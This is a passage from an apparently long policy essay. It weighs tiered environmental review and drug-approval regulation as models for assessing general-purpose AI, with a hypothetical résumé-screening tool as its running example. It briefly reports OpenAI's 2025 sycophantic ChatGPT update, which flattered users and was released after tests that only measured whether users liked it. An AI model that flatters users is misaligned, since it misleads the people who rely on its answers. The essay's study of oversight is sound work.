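Suppose the developer finds that its model tends to treat undated periods as time without work. It reports this and advises that any product that ranks people should treat missing dates as unknown. The vendor can then go straight to checking whether its parser drops dates and how that affects the ranking. The hospital group can check how applicants with career breaks fare, as well as its overall selection rates. Together, they could catch a fault that each might have missed alone.

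Tiered assessment depends on somebody connecting the tiers. In the solar case, the same bureau wrote the broad review, received the later applications and could reject them, so it knew which questions it had postponed. Nobody has that job in the hiring case. The vendor can ignore the developer's advice, and each party can leave the question of bias to another. The developer can do so because bias depends on the use, the vendor because it depends on the customer's cut-off, and the hospital group because it assumes that whoever built the tool tested it.

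Environmental tiering has a similar weakness. Reviewers may put off a question in a broad review until the details are known, then treat it as settled in a later one. But both documents are normally public, so an opponent of the project can compare them and challenge the omission in court. An applicant rejected by the hiring tool would need internal documents from two companies to make the same comparison, and might not know which companies to ask.

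The other difficulty is that the model changes between the tiers. A desert changes little between the bureau's study and a company's application to build. But the vendor trains the model further, and the developer's error rates then describe a model that is no longer in the product. The developer may also replace the model while the vendor is still selling the tool. Five years would be far too long to rely on a broad assessment of an AI model.

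A workable approach would tie the broad assessment to one version of the model and have the vendor repeat the developer's tests after training the model further. If the model mishandled 2 per cent of résumés with career breaks before that training and 6 per cent afterwards, the vendor would know it could no longer rely on the developer's result. The vendor can make this comparison only if the developer shares the tests.

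Tiering also helps environmental reviewers look for "cumulative effects", their term for harm that builds up across many projects. For example, a review of one solar plant may miss the combined effect of twenty plants drawing on the same groundwater, which a review of the whole programme can look for. Similarly, if hundreds of employers use the same hiring tool, a fault in its parser may lead all of them to reject the same applicant, although each employer sees only its own rejection. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleges harm of this kind. The vendor can look for it more easily than any employer can, if its contracts let it compare applicants across customers.

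### How far downstream an assessor must look

A broad assessment needs a limit, because the effects of a railway or a model have no natural end. NEPA requires federal agencies to evaluate a project's "reasonably foreseeable" effects, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The Uinta Basin Railway would obviously lead to more drilling, since its main purpose was to carry oil. But the Board did not fully analyse the effects of the drilling or of refining the oil.

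Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the approval because it considered the drilling and refining reasonably foreseeable indirect effects of the line, according to the law firm Sidley. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that the lower court should have deferred more to the Board's judgement and was wrong to read NEPA as requiring a study of upstream and downstream projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, accepted that a project's own effects can count even when they occur far away, as when run-off from a building site harms fish many miles away.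 But an agency may leave out the effects of a separate project, such as an oil well, even if it can foresee that its own decision will encourage that project.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. The Board could not lawfully refuse a railway because of the cargo it would carry, so in their view it was not responsible for the effects of producing and refining oil.

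Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Kranz and Perls (2025) write in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the Court narrowed the required scope of reviews. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says little in the ruling was new, because earlier decisions had already limited how closely courts could examine a review.

The ruling concerns public agencies and does not bind AI developers, but the two opinions suggest different ways to limit a developer's assessment. Under Kavanaugh's approach, a model's tendency to misread missing dates is like run-off. It affects every product built on the model, so the developer should study it. The vendor's ranking would be a separate project that the developer could leave out, but that is reasonable only if someone else examines the ranking. Other authorities regulate oil wells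 and refineries, whereas discrimination law is often applied to a hiring tool only after an applicant complains.

Sotomayor's approach would require the developer to assess more, because a developer can choose its customers and forbid uses, whereas a railway generally has to accept lawful cargo. If responsibility depends on the power to refuse, the developer should study the model's use in hiring at least closely enough to decide whether to allow it and on what conditions. This approach seems to fit general-purpose models better, because it limits the assessment to matters the assessor can do something about. It is less helpful for models that anyone can download, because the developer gives up most of its control on release.

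### The American rules in December 2026

Much of the procedure that writers on AI have in mind when they cite NEPA is no longer set out in government-wide rules. The statute is short, and for decades most of the detail on scoping, public comment and tiering came from regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office. CEQ says it removed those regulations through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026, following an order from President Trump.

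Agencies have since written their own procedures. Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* records that six departments and the federal energy regulator changed their rules in July 2025, in several cases replacing regulations with non-binding guidance. The Department of the Interior, which includes the bureau that reviewed solar power, dropped over 80 per cent of its NEPA regulations in February 2026. The Sabin Center's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* adds that the department no longer requires analysis of direct, indirect and cumulative effects.

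Congress then changed the statute through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (CBS News, 2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of the federal process for energy and infrastructure projects. The bill as introduced in September was in line with *Seven County*. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) explains that it directed agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project, and to exclude effects that are speculative, separated from the project by time or place, or caused by other projects.

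Bookbinder (2026) opposed the bill in a memo titled *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, objecting that it would exempt more projects, let state or tribal reviews replace federal ones whatever their quality, and make the remaining duties unenforceable in court. Supporters argued that quicker and more predictable decisions would help build power lines and renewable energy projects. Both descriptions predate the final vote, so they are a better guide to the bill's aims than to the wording that became law.

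Even before the signing, Farber (2026) judged in *What's Left of NEPA?* that the past three years had dramatically weakened the law. Congress and the agencies were largely responding to complaints about delay, so the changes don't show that the older procedure is a bad model for AI. But they do make "NEPA for AI" an ambiguous proposal. The older rules would require a developer to consider indirect and cumulative effects, which account for most of the uncertainty about a general-purpose model, while the newer approach could let it leave many of them out.

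### From environmental impacts to algorithmic ones

Scholars began proposing algorithmic impact assessments in the late 2010s. Canada now requires one from federal bodies that automate decisions, and the EU requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, gives the fullest account of why the idea might work and how companies might defeat it. Selbst identifies two aims. The first is to make the people who build a system think about its effects while it is still easy to change. The second is to leave a record of their decisions and reasons, so that regulators can learn from it and hold the company to it.

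Selbst thinks impact assessment is most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people able to estimate them have too little incentive to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. General-purpose models meet all these conditions. But if only the company has the necessary knowledge, the regulator has to rely on the company to do the assessment well. Selbst expects the profit motive and fear of liability to interfere, at least at first, so that early reflection on social effects will often be half-hearted. He doubts that private assessors would solve this, because they would depend on the industry for income and for a reputation as agreeable partners.

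He is more hopeful about the record, which can be useful even if not every company complies fully. The hiring vendor might note that it considered treating career breaks as unknown but decided against it because customers wanted a simple score. After several such records, a regulator would know which design choice to ask about. But fear of liability could also make the record less useful, since a lawyer worried about discrimination claims might well advise the vendor not to write that note.

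Selbst's main examples are a discriminatory hiring algorithm, an unexplained loan refusal and an unsafe medical system. Each involves a system with a known use, so his argument applies more directly to the vendor and the hospital group than to the developer. This fits with his later article with Wang and colleagues, which argues for regulating applications instead of models.

Metcalf and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even if every company were honest. They argue that an impact is a measure that stands in for a harm, not the harm itself, and that the parties to an assessment have to agree on this measure before anyone can act. For example, an environmental study might estimate the concentration of a toxin in a river, while the harm is that a child who drinks the water gets ill. Linking the two takes a chemist, a doctor and perhaps a psychologist who studies how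 exposed children learn. If nobody makes the link, a project can meet its target for the river while people still fall ill.

The hiring tool shows how this could happen. It failed the four-fifths rule because it passed only 35 women for every 50 men. If the vendor adjusts it to pass 43 women, the ratio rises to 86 per cent and the tool meets the rule. But if recruiters barely look at the eight additional women, those women are no more likely to be hired, and the adjustment has reduced the measured impact without reducing the harm.

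Assessors still need such measures, because a regulator cannot compare a thousand products by reading about the lives of the people each one affects. Metcalf and colleagues want measures that are as close as possible to the harm, chosen with the help of several kinds of expert and of the people affected. For the hiring tool, job offers would be a better measure than the share of applications passed to a recruiter. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because its measures, such as the rate of invented facts, are several steps removed from harm to any particular person.

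Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, compared five kinds of impact assessment, including environmental, privacy and fiscal ones, and found that all five share ten components, including a triggering event, a deadline, public access, assessors and a means of redress. They consider it crucial that assessors are independent of both the actor being assessed and the forum that holds it to account. They also warn that algorithmic harms are often spread thinly over many people or come from several layers of separately managed systems. Earlier kinds of assessment were not designed for such harms. For example, applicants rejected by an algorithm have no obvious way to find each other, whereas the people living near a railway can be identified.

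AI impact assessment is far less settled than the environmental impact assessment it derives from. Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno, in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, cite a review of 38 methods that differed widely in their process and the issues they covered. Some concentrated on biased data and others on ethics or privacy, and some required publication while others were for internal use. Skoric and colleagues accept that no single method will suit every system, but think common criteria would leave developers less room to put their own interests first. One criterion is whether the organisation can stop if the assessment finds too much harm.

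### A classroom test

Few researchers have checked whether filling in an impact assessment changes what people notice. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested this with 38 students in an AI ethics course, all with some machine learning training. In one 80-minute online class, the students worked in teams of three or four, playing the roles of a machine learning scientist, a product manager and someone representing users or job applicants.

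Every team imagined working for a company with a lifelike video chatbot. For half the students, the chatbot was a general-purpose product whose users would decide what kind of character to talk to, and for the other half, the company was adapting it to hold first interviews with job candidates. Each team completed one of three real templates, from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, the Canadian Treasury Board or Microsoft. Microsoft's template is a document with tables to fill in, while the American and Canadian forms are mostly closed questions on a website. The Canadian form also calculates a score that determines which safeguards an agency must adopt.

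The students answered the same questions before and after, and half changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The rating for how much responsibility machine learning experts bear rose from 4.24 to 4.50.

These shifts were small, as was the group, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no comparison group that discussed the product without a template, so some of the change may have come from the discussion alone. The written answers are better evidence that the forms mattered. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and nobody with another template did. Several who used the American form began to worry about children, and only that form included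 questions about them. A template can evidently draw attention to a harm, which suggests that assessors may overlook harms its designers left out.

Johnson and Heidari had expected the forms to work less well for the general-purpose chatbot than for the other product, and the students' comments supported this for all three forms. Students made this complaint most often about the Canadian form, which requires the system's end use. One student wrote that the questionnaire seemed to be for someone who both creates a model and applies it in a given field. Others said they had to invent uses to answer the questions, or choose a single role for human staff when several were possible.

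Even so, concern rose more among students with the general-purpose chatbot (by 0.47 points) than among those with the interviewing product (0.16). The forms may therefore have made students uneasy about a general-purpose system more than they helped them say what could go wrong with it.

The students had only a paragraph about an imaginary product, with nothing on its training data or design. Some found the legal terms unfamiliar, and none had a recruiter's experience. Johnson and Heidari acknowledge that the exercise is no substitute for a study inside real organisations, although they point out that companies also know little about a product when they are supposed to start assessing it. A more basic limit is that the study recorded what the students worried about, and nobody could check whether they had foreseen the right harms because the product was imaginary.

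### Assessment by the people affected

The students who spoke for job applicants were role-playing. Environmental review brings in real residents through public comment, but usually after an agency has chosen the questions and drafted the answers. In 2023 the American research institute Data & Society began the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which tries to involve people earlier and for longer. The institute reasons that people who live with a system know things about its effects that its builders do not.

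In one pilot, community members tried to provoke failures in a chatbot intended for survivors of gender-based violence. In others, community organisations helped assess a city government's trial of object detection software, and workers collected their own data on whether algorithms were setting unfair wages. The lab also lists a community-led assessment of the social and environmental effects of data centres, the kind of project for which NEPA was written.

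Nurses returning from a career break could do something similar for the hiring tool by showing the vendor how people like them describe their time away. This would supply test résumés that an engineer might not think to write. But Watkins and colleagues caution that public participation does not amount to accountability to the public. The nurses might find the fault and explain it clearly, and the vendor could still leave the ranking unchanged.

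Deciding whom to invite is also harder for a general-purpose model. The railway affects people along its route and the hiring tool affects applicants, but the model behind the tool could affect almost anybody. Participation therefore suits the narrower tiers best. One way to extend it to the model is to choose a topic instead of a product. The lab took part in such an exercise on election misinformation. A developer could recruit election officials and voters to discuss that topic without knowing which products people will build.

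## What clinical trials and drug approval offer and where they stop

Drug companies can test a new drug by giving it to some patients and not to others, whereas environmental reviewers have to predict a railway's effects without such a comparison. A regulator uses the trial results to decide whether the company may sell the drug. Many people who want developers to prove that AI is safe before releasing it therefore cite drug approval as an example to follow. But a drug company has to say what its drug is for before anyone can test whether it works, and the developer of a general-purpose model can do this for only some of the model's uses.

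### From the first dose to approval

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on people in several phases. In Phase I, researchers give it to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, to find out whether it is toxic and what dose people can tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to patients with the disease, often a few hundred, to see whether it seems to work. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. They assign the treatments at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference in their health is probably due to the drug. Phase IV trials take place after approval.

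The company applies to sell the drug for a particular indication, which is the condition the drug will treat, often in specified patients. The indication determines whom the researchers recruit, what they measure and how much harm is acceptable. A drug that makes patients' hair fall out may be worth taking for leukaemia but not for hay fever. The regulator therefore decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for that indication, not whether the drug is safe in general.

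Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls this system "approval regulation". It combines compulsory experiments with a regulator's power to refuse the product. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than companies would demand of themselves, so companies run more experiments. They also have reason to behave well after approval, since most of their future profit depends on drugs that the same regulator has yet to approve.

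Even large trials can miss rare harms. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 1/2,000)^3000, or about 22 per cent. If a million people then took the drug, about 500 would suffer liver failure. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that finds no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, even if those conversations resemble real ones.

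### Who does what in a trial

The sponsor, usually the company that wants to sell the drug, organises and pays for the trial and submits the results to the regulator. It need not have discovered the drug. The investigators, usually doctors, recruit and treat the patients. Before recruitment starts, an ethics committee checks that the risks to participants are reasonable and that people will understand what they are agreeing to.

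Many large trials also have a data-monitoring board, a group of outside experts who look at the results while the trial is running. They can find out which patients received the drug, which the investigators often cannot, and can recommend stopping the trial early if the drug is doing harm. The regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug.

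When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to ChatGPT in 2025, it did most of these jobs itself, from designing the tests to deciding to go ahead. A drug company would have had to convince people outside the company. No one filled the role of the ethics committee, and the users who received the update had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Prescribing beyond the indication

Doctors may prescribe a drug "off-label", for a condition it was not approved to treat. For example, the US FDA approved propranolol for high blood pressure and several other conditions, but doctors also prescribe it to musicians with stage fright. Off-label prescribing is common for children and cancer patients, partly because companies often have not run trials of the treatment a particular patient needs.

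The FDA regulates what companies sell and what they claim, but generally not how doctors practise, so it has not judged the off-label use. The company is still responsible for the drug's quality and for warning about dangers it knows of, and it generally may not promote the unapproved use. The doctor is responsible for the decision to prescribe, and a careless doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the right to practise. Carpenter points out that professional standards and, less visibly, liability law govern how people use drugs after approval. Insurers can also refuse to pay for a treatment they consider useless.

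In hiring, the nearest equivalent to the doctor is a recruiter who pastes applications into a general office assistant. Some evidence exists from earlier tests, such as how often the model invents facts, and the recruiter, like the doctor, has to judge whether it applies to the new use. But recruiters need no licence and may never have seen the test results. They also work for the hospital group, whereas a doctor has a duty to the patient. A patient knows about the prescription and can say that the drug isn't helping, but a rejected applicant may not know that anyone used a model.

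The comparison is also limited because a drug prescribed off-label has been assessed for at least one use, while a general-purpose model may not have been. Medicine can tolerate a good deal of unassessed use because trained people with a duty to the patient make the decisions. Anyone who cites off-label prescribing to defend releasing a model for every purpose would need to explain who will take on that role for AI.

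### Where an "FDA for AI" would put its gate

Much of the current debate goes back to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. The institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models with the FDA's Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category, and concluded that the models were at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous.

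The institute recommended requiring developers to get approval before they put a model on the market, because market release is the most obvious point from which risks can spread. Developers would have to prove that the model is safe, and outside auditors would check their work. In high-risk areas, a product built on the model would need a second approval, so the hiring tool might need two approvals, one for the developer's model and one for the vendor's product.

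The institute acknowledged weaknesses in its plan. Medical devices are not general-purpose, and the FDA mostly judges them in narrow contexts, so its methods might miss unexpected capabilities and risks to society as a whole. To address this, the institute suggested new exploratory tests and more monitoring after release. It also warned that compliance costs could favour large companies, and that a regulator might rely too much on the industry's own experts.

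The AI Now Institute, an American research group, convened specialists in drugs, law and AI to discuss the same idea. The resulting memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, favours requiring approval at the application stage, where an assessor can most readily check whether a product is safe and works. Someone assessing the underlying model would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. For underlying models, the memo suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread from one institution to others. It still recommends that developers document their models, because whoever assesses an application will need the information. The participants did not always agree, so the memo is more a summary of their discussion than a joint position.

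AI Now also argues that AI policy has concentrated on harm and neglected whether products work. A drug company has to show both safety and benefit, because nobody can say how much harm is acceptable without knowing what patients get in return. For the hiring tool, the question would be whether it finds better nurses than recruiters do. If it does not, even a small amount of discrimination is hard to justify. A general-purpose model is harder to assess this way because its developer rarely makes a claim specific enough to test.

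The two institutes disagree less if the gates have different purposes. A regulator could use the first gate to test whether a model gives substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and leave uses such as hiring to the second. The first gate would then not require a list of every use. But passing it would mean only that testers had not found the dangerous capabilities they looked for, which would not establish that the model is safe.

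Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, has since supported the idea. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported his proposal in October. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Hinton said that getting a drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least a similar requirement. The cost would be easier to copy than the method, because drug companies spend much of that money testing a drug for a stated indication, and an AI developer would first have to decide what it was trying to show.

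In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill proposes a public register for AI modelled on those for clinical trials. Organisations would register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. The assessments could be small pilots or simulations, and only high-risk systems would have to meet set thresholds. A register would make it harder for companies to hide unfavourable test results, but it cannot solve the problem of unknown uses.

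### The conditions that make approval work

Carpenter is more cautious than either institute. His preliminary essay describes what drug regulators can take for granted. They can identify the product and the company responsible for it. Companies can't easily develop a drug or run a trial without regulators knowing, and everyone broadly agrees on how to read the results. Regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so reviewers know to look for liver damage and have long experience estimating its probability.

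General-purpose models do not fit this description well, partly because it is unclear what counts as a product. A vendor can adapt a model with little compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If every adapted version needs approval, the regulator will have too many to examine properly, but if none does, a dangerous version may go unexamined.

A regulator can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But a thousand organisations using one model may each have given it different instructions, so a low average failure rate is weaker evidence of how often the model will fail for any one of them.

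Carpenter's deepest objection is that overall risk can't be calculated if nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Statisticians calculate a drug's overall risk by listing separate outcomes, including very unlikely ones, and adding up their probabilities. Medicine took a century or more to build a reasonably complete list for most drugs. Carpenter suggests that AI regulators may need what he calls "speculative pathology", in which imagining possible harms matters at least as much as assigning probabilities to them.

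A defender of approval could reply that AI testers don't need large samples because they can deliberately attack a model to find how it fails, much as banking regulators test whether a bank would survive a crash. Carpenter takes this argument seriously but knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a product's release. Someone would also still have to decide which results should block a model's release.

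He leaves open the possibility of approval. It would be more practical if only a few companies could afford to build the most capable models, since a regulator could then identify and monitor those companies. Governments could also try parts of an approval system and reverse them if they fail. Finding the companies therefore seems an easier problem for the regulator to solve than listing the harms.

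### How the FDA is approaching general-purpose models

The FDA now faces this problem too, because manufacturers want to build medical devices on general-purpose models. In August 2026 it published a nonbinding discussion paper for comment, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not propose a change in policy. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device then on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency has little experience with such devices.

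The device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, not the model underneath it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But the manufacturer may know little about that model. The law firm Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the model can determine what a device refuses to do and how it words its answers, while its developer keeps the details secret.

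The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" to deal with this. The developer would send the agency confidential information about its model, and a device manufacturer could refer to the file, with the developer's permission, when applying for approval. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that filing would not authorise the model for any use.

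So the FDA, the agency that others want to copy, decides at the level of the application, as AI Now recommended. This only weakly supports AI Now's argument, because the FDA regulates medical products, and a general-purpose model is not one merely because somebody could build a medical device on it. The master file may be the more useful idea for other fields. It would let the developer of the model behind the hiring tool give a regulator the model's error rates for résumés with missing dates without publishing them, although the vendor would gain little if it could not see them either.

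The FDA is also considering a test of competence modelled on the training of doctors. Medical schools cannot test a student on every patient they will ever meet, so they set examinations, supervise the student's practice and leave later checks to others. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how a manufacturer might first test a device's medical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety, then confirm the results with real or realistic patients. One method is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output.

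This looks better suited to a general-purpose system than a trial for one indication is. But an examination works for doctors partly because people who can answer hard questions about kidneys can usually also read a date correctly and notice that a patient is upset. A model may pass the examination and still lack an ability the examiners took for granted, so the second step matters more for a model than for a doctor.

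The amount of evidence the manufacturer needs would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a mistake would be. If the same approach were applied to hiring, a tool that highlights qualifications for a recruiter would need less evidence than one that rejects applicants by itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure but recommends refining it. The Chamber represents both device makers and developers of general-purpose models, so its support suggests that the industry could accept the approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach would protect patients.

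The paper raises the harder question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) reports that a national commission in Britain has made a similar recommendation. New AI devices would first receive a provisional "L-plate" authorisation, named after the plates learner drivers display, and manufacturers would have to prove safety in real use before full approval.

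This would let assessors learn about uses they could not foresee. But AI Now observes that a regulator has most influence over a company before approval, when the company cannot yet sell its product, and that the FDA's ability to act drops considerably afterwards. The exchange would therefore postpone evidence until the regulator is less able to use it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that FDA guidance already allows such an exchange for some devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should set the requirements for judging a device whose answers vary.

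### A trial of one tool in one use

A Swedish trial of breast screening shows what researchers can learn about AI when the use is fixed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who were randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray examination without AI. In the other group, AI software sorted examinations by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

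The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

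AI support only had to be "non-inferior", which the team had defined before looking at the results as ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The upper limit of 1.18 corresponds to an 18 per cent increase, so AI support passed. Developers of general-purpose models have trouble setting this kind of acceptance criterion. The team could set one because everyone agreed on what the software was for and which mistake mattered most.

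Radiologists with AI support also detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support cut the reading workload in the same trial by 44.2 per cent.

These are strong results for one setup. The trial used a single product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It also involved one country, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in an expert reaction, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026). The trial had no data on race or ethnicity. A hospital elsewhere would have good reason to try the software, but also to check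 its own results.

The hospital group could use the same design for its hiring tool. It would assign applications at random to the tool or to recruiters, then compare how many qualified applicants with career breaks reached an interview. The result would apply to that version of the tool, those jobs and that cut-off. If the vendor later replaced the underlying model, the group would need at least a smaller test to check that the result still held.

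Such trials are rare for general-purpose AI, even in medicine. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 AI-related trials registered on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and finds hardly any that test generative AI by following its use from the start of the study. It also notes that AI products often change while researchers are testing them. The main result of the Swedish trial was published more than four and a half years after the first woman was assigned to a group.

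### A trial of several models and one question

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that investigated a capability-based risk by testing whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do work similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, and nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

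The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so, whereas the team had expected about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. The difference between the groups was not significant, but this is not good evidence that AI made no difference, because with so few successes the confidence interval was very wide. It ranged from participants with AI being about a quarter as likely to succeed as the others to being more than two and a half times as likely.

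Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the team designed an analysis that combined the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

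The trial divided the work much as a medical trial does. An ethics board approved the plan, an independent statistician assigned the participants, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design. The main difference from a drug trial was that the models were already on sale and no regulator was waiting for the result.

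The models also changed during the study. Participants gained access to a new OpenAI model about two weeks before the end and a new Anthropic model four days before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the version fixed, since otherwise nobody can tell which model caused an effect. Hong and colleagues gave up some of that precision to reflect what a real novice could have used. Such results become outdated quickly whether or not the version is fixed. The participants used Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and by November 2026 Google had published a safety report on Gemini 4.

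Another experiment, which tested work on a computer instead of at a laboratory bench, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI did better than those without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two experiments, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as novices who had only the internet. The models often did better still when working alone, which suggests that some novices lowered the models' performance.

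The findings are compatible, because language models may help much more with analysing data than with keeping cells alive. But a developer could make its model look harmless by citing only the laboratory trial, while a critic could cite only the computer tasks to make it look alarming. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

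This is also why a trial cannot certify a general-purpose model. Hong and colleagues tested one question about models in a single summer, and their answer was more informative than a score on a biology examination, but it doesn't show whether the same models misread career breaks. If a developer released three versions a year and wanted trials of 100 important uses for each, it would need 300 trials a year and would still miss the uses it had not thought of. Trials are more useful for a few severe risks and for particular products whose owners have decided what they are for.

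### Watching what happens after release

Drug regulators expect to learn about some harms only after approval. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, which the FDA collects in a database. A report does not prove that the drug caused the problem, and many problems go unreported. To interpret the number of reports, investigators also need to know how many people took the drug, because forty cases of liver failure would be alarming among 1,000 patients but might be a coincidence among ten million.

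For AI, usage data can supply that number and incident reports can supply the cases. Usage data record how often people use a model and for what, which can reveal uses the developer never considered. An incident report describes a harm or a near miss. If recruiters reported 20 wrongful rejections to the vendor, the vendor would need to know how many applications the tool had screened and how many of the rejections anyone had checked. If recruiters had checked a random 1 per cent of the rejections, the true number of wrongful rejections would probably be closer to 2,000.

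Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommend four kinds of disclosure:

- how people use models, by region, industry and task, including high-risk uses and the products built on them
- research on wider effects, such as those on jobs, energy use and the spread of synthetic media
- safety incidents, violations of the terms of use and what the company did about them
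- feedback from users and how the company responds to it

They found, using evidence up to about early 2025, that developers collected some of this information but generally did not share it. They name Anthropic's work as an early exception. Its Clio system groups conversations by topic so that analysts can study patterns without reading each one, and its Economic Index reports how people use its models in different kinds of work. Such figures can show that people use a chatbot to write or assess job applications, but not whether an employer then rejected the right people.

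Staged release limits the damage while this evidence comes in. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes how a developer tests the base model, a product team tests the particular use, and the product then goes through silent trials, pilots and a gradual rollout. The hospital group could first let the tool score applications without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with the recruiters' decisions. Next, it could use the tool for one type of job, with recruiters still reading every rejected application, and extend it only if the results held up.

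A gradual rollout helps only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic update showed that users liked it, but users liking a model, like patients enjoying a drug, is weak evidence that it is safe. Small trials also reveal little about rare harms, or about harms that appear only when many organisations use the same model.

### Who holds the evidence

In medicine, one doctor often knows what drug a patient took, why, and what happened next. In the hiring case, this information is spread among organisations that have reasons not to share it:

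| Evidence | Who holds it | Main obstacles to sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests to the model | Developer | Commercial secrecy; requests do not reveal the outcome |
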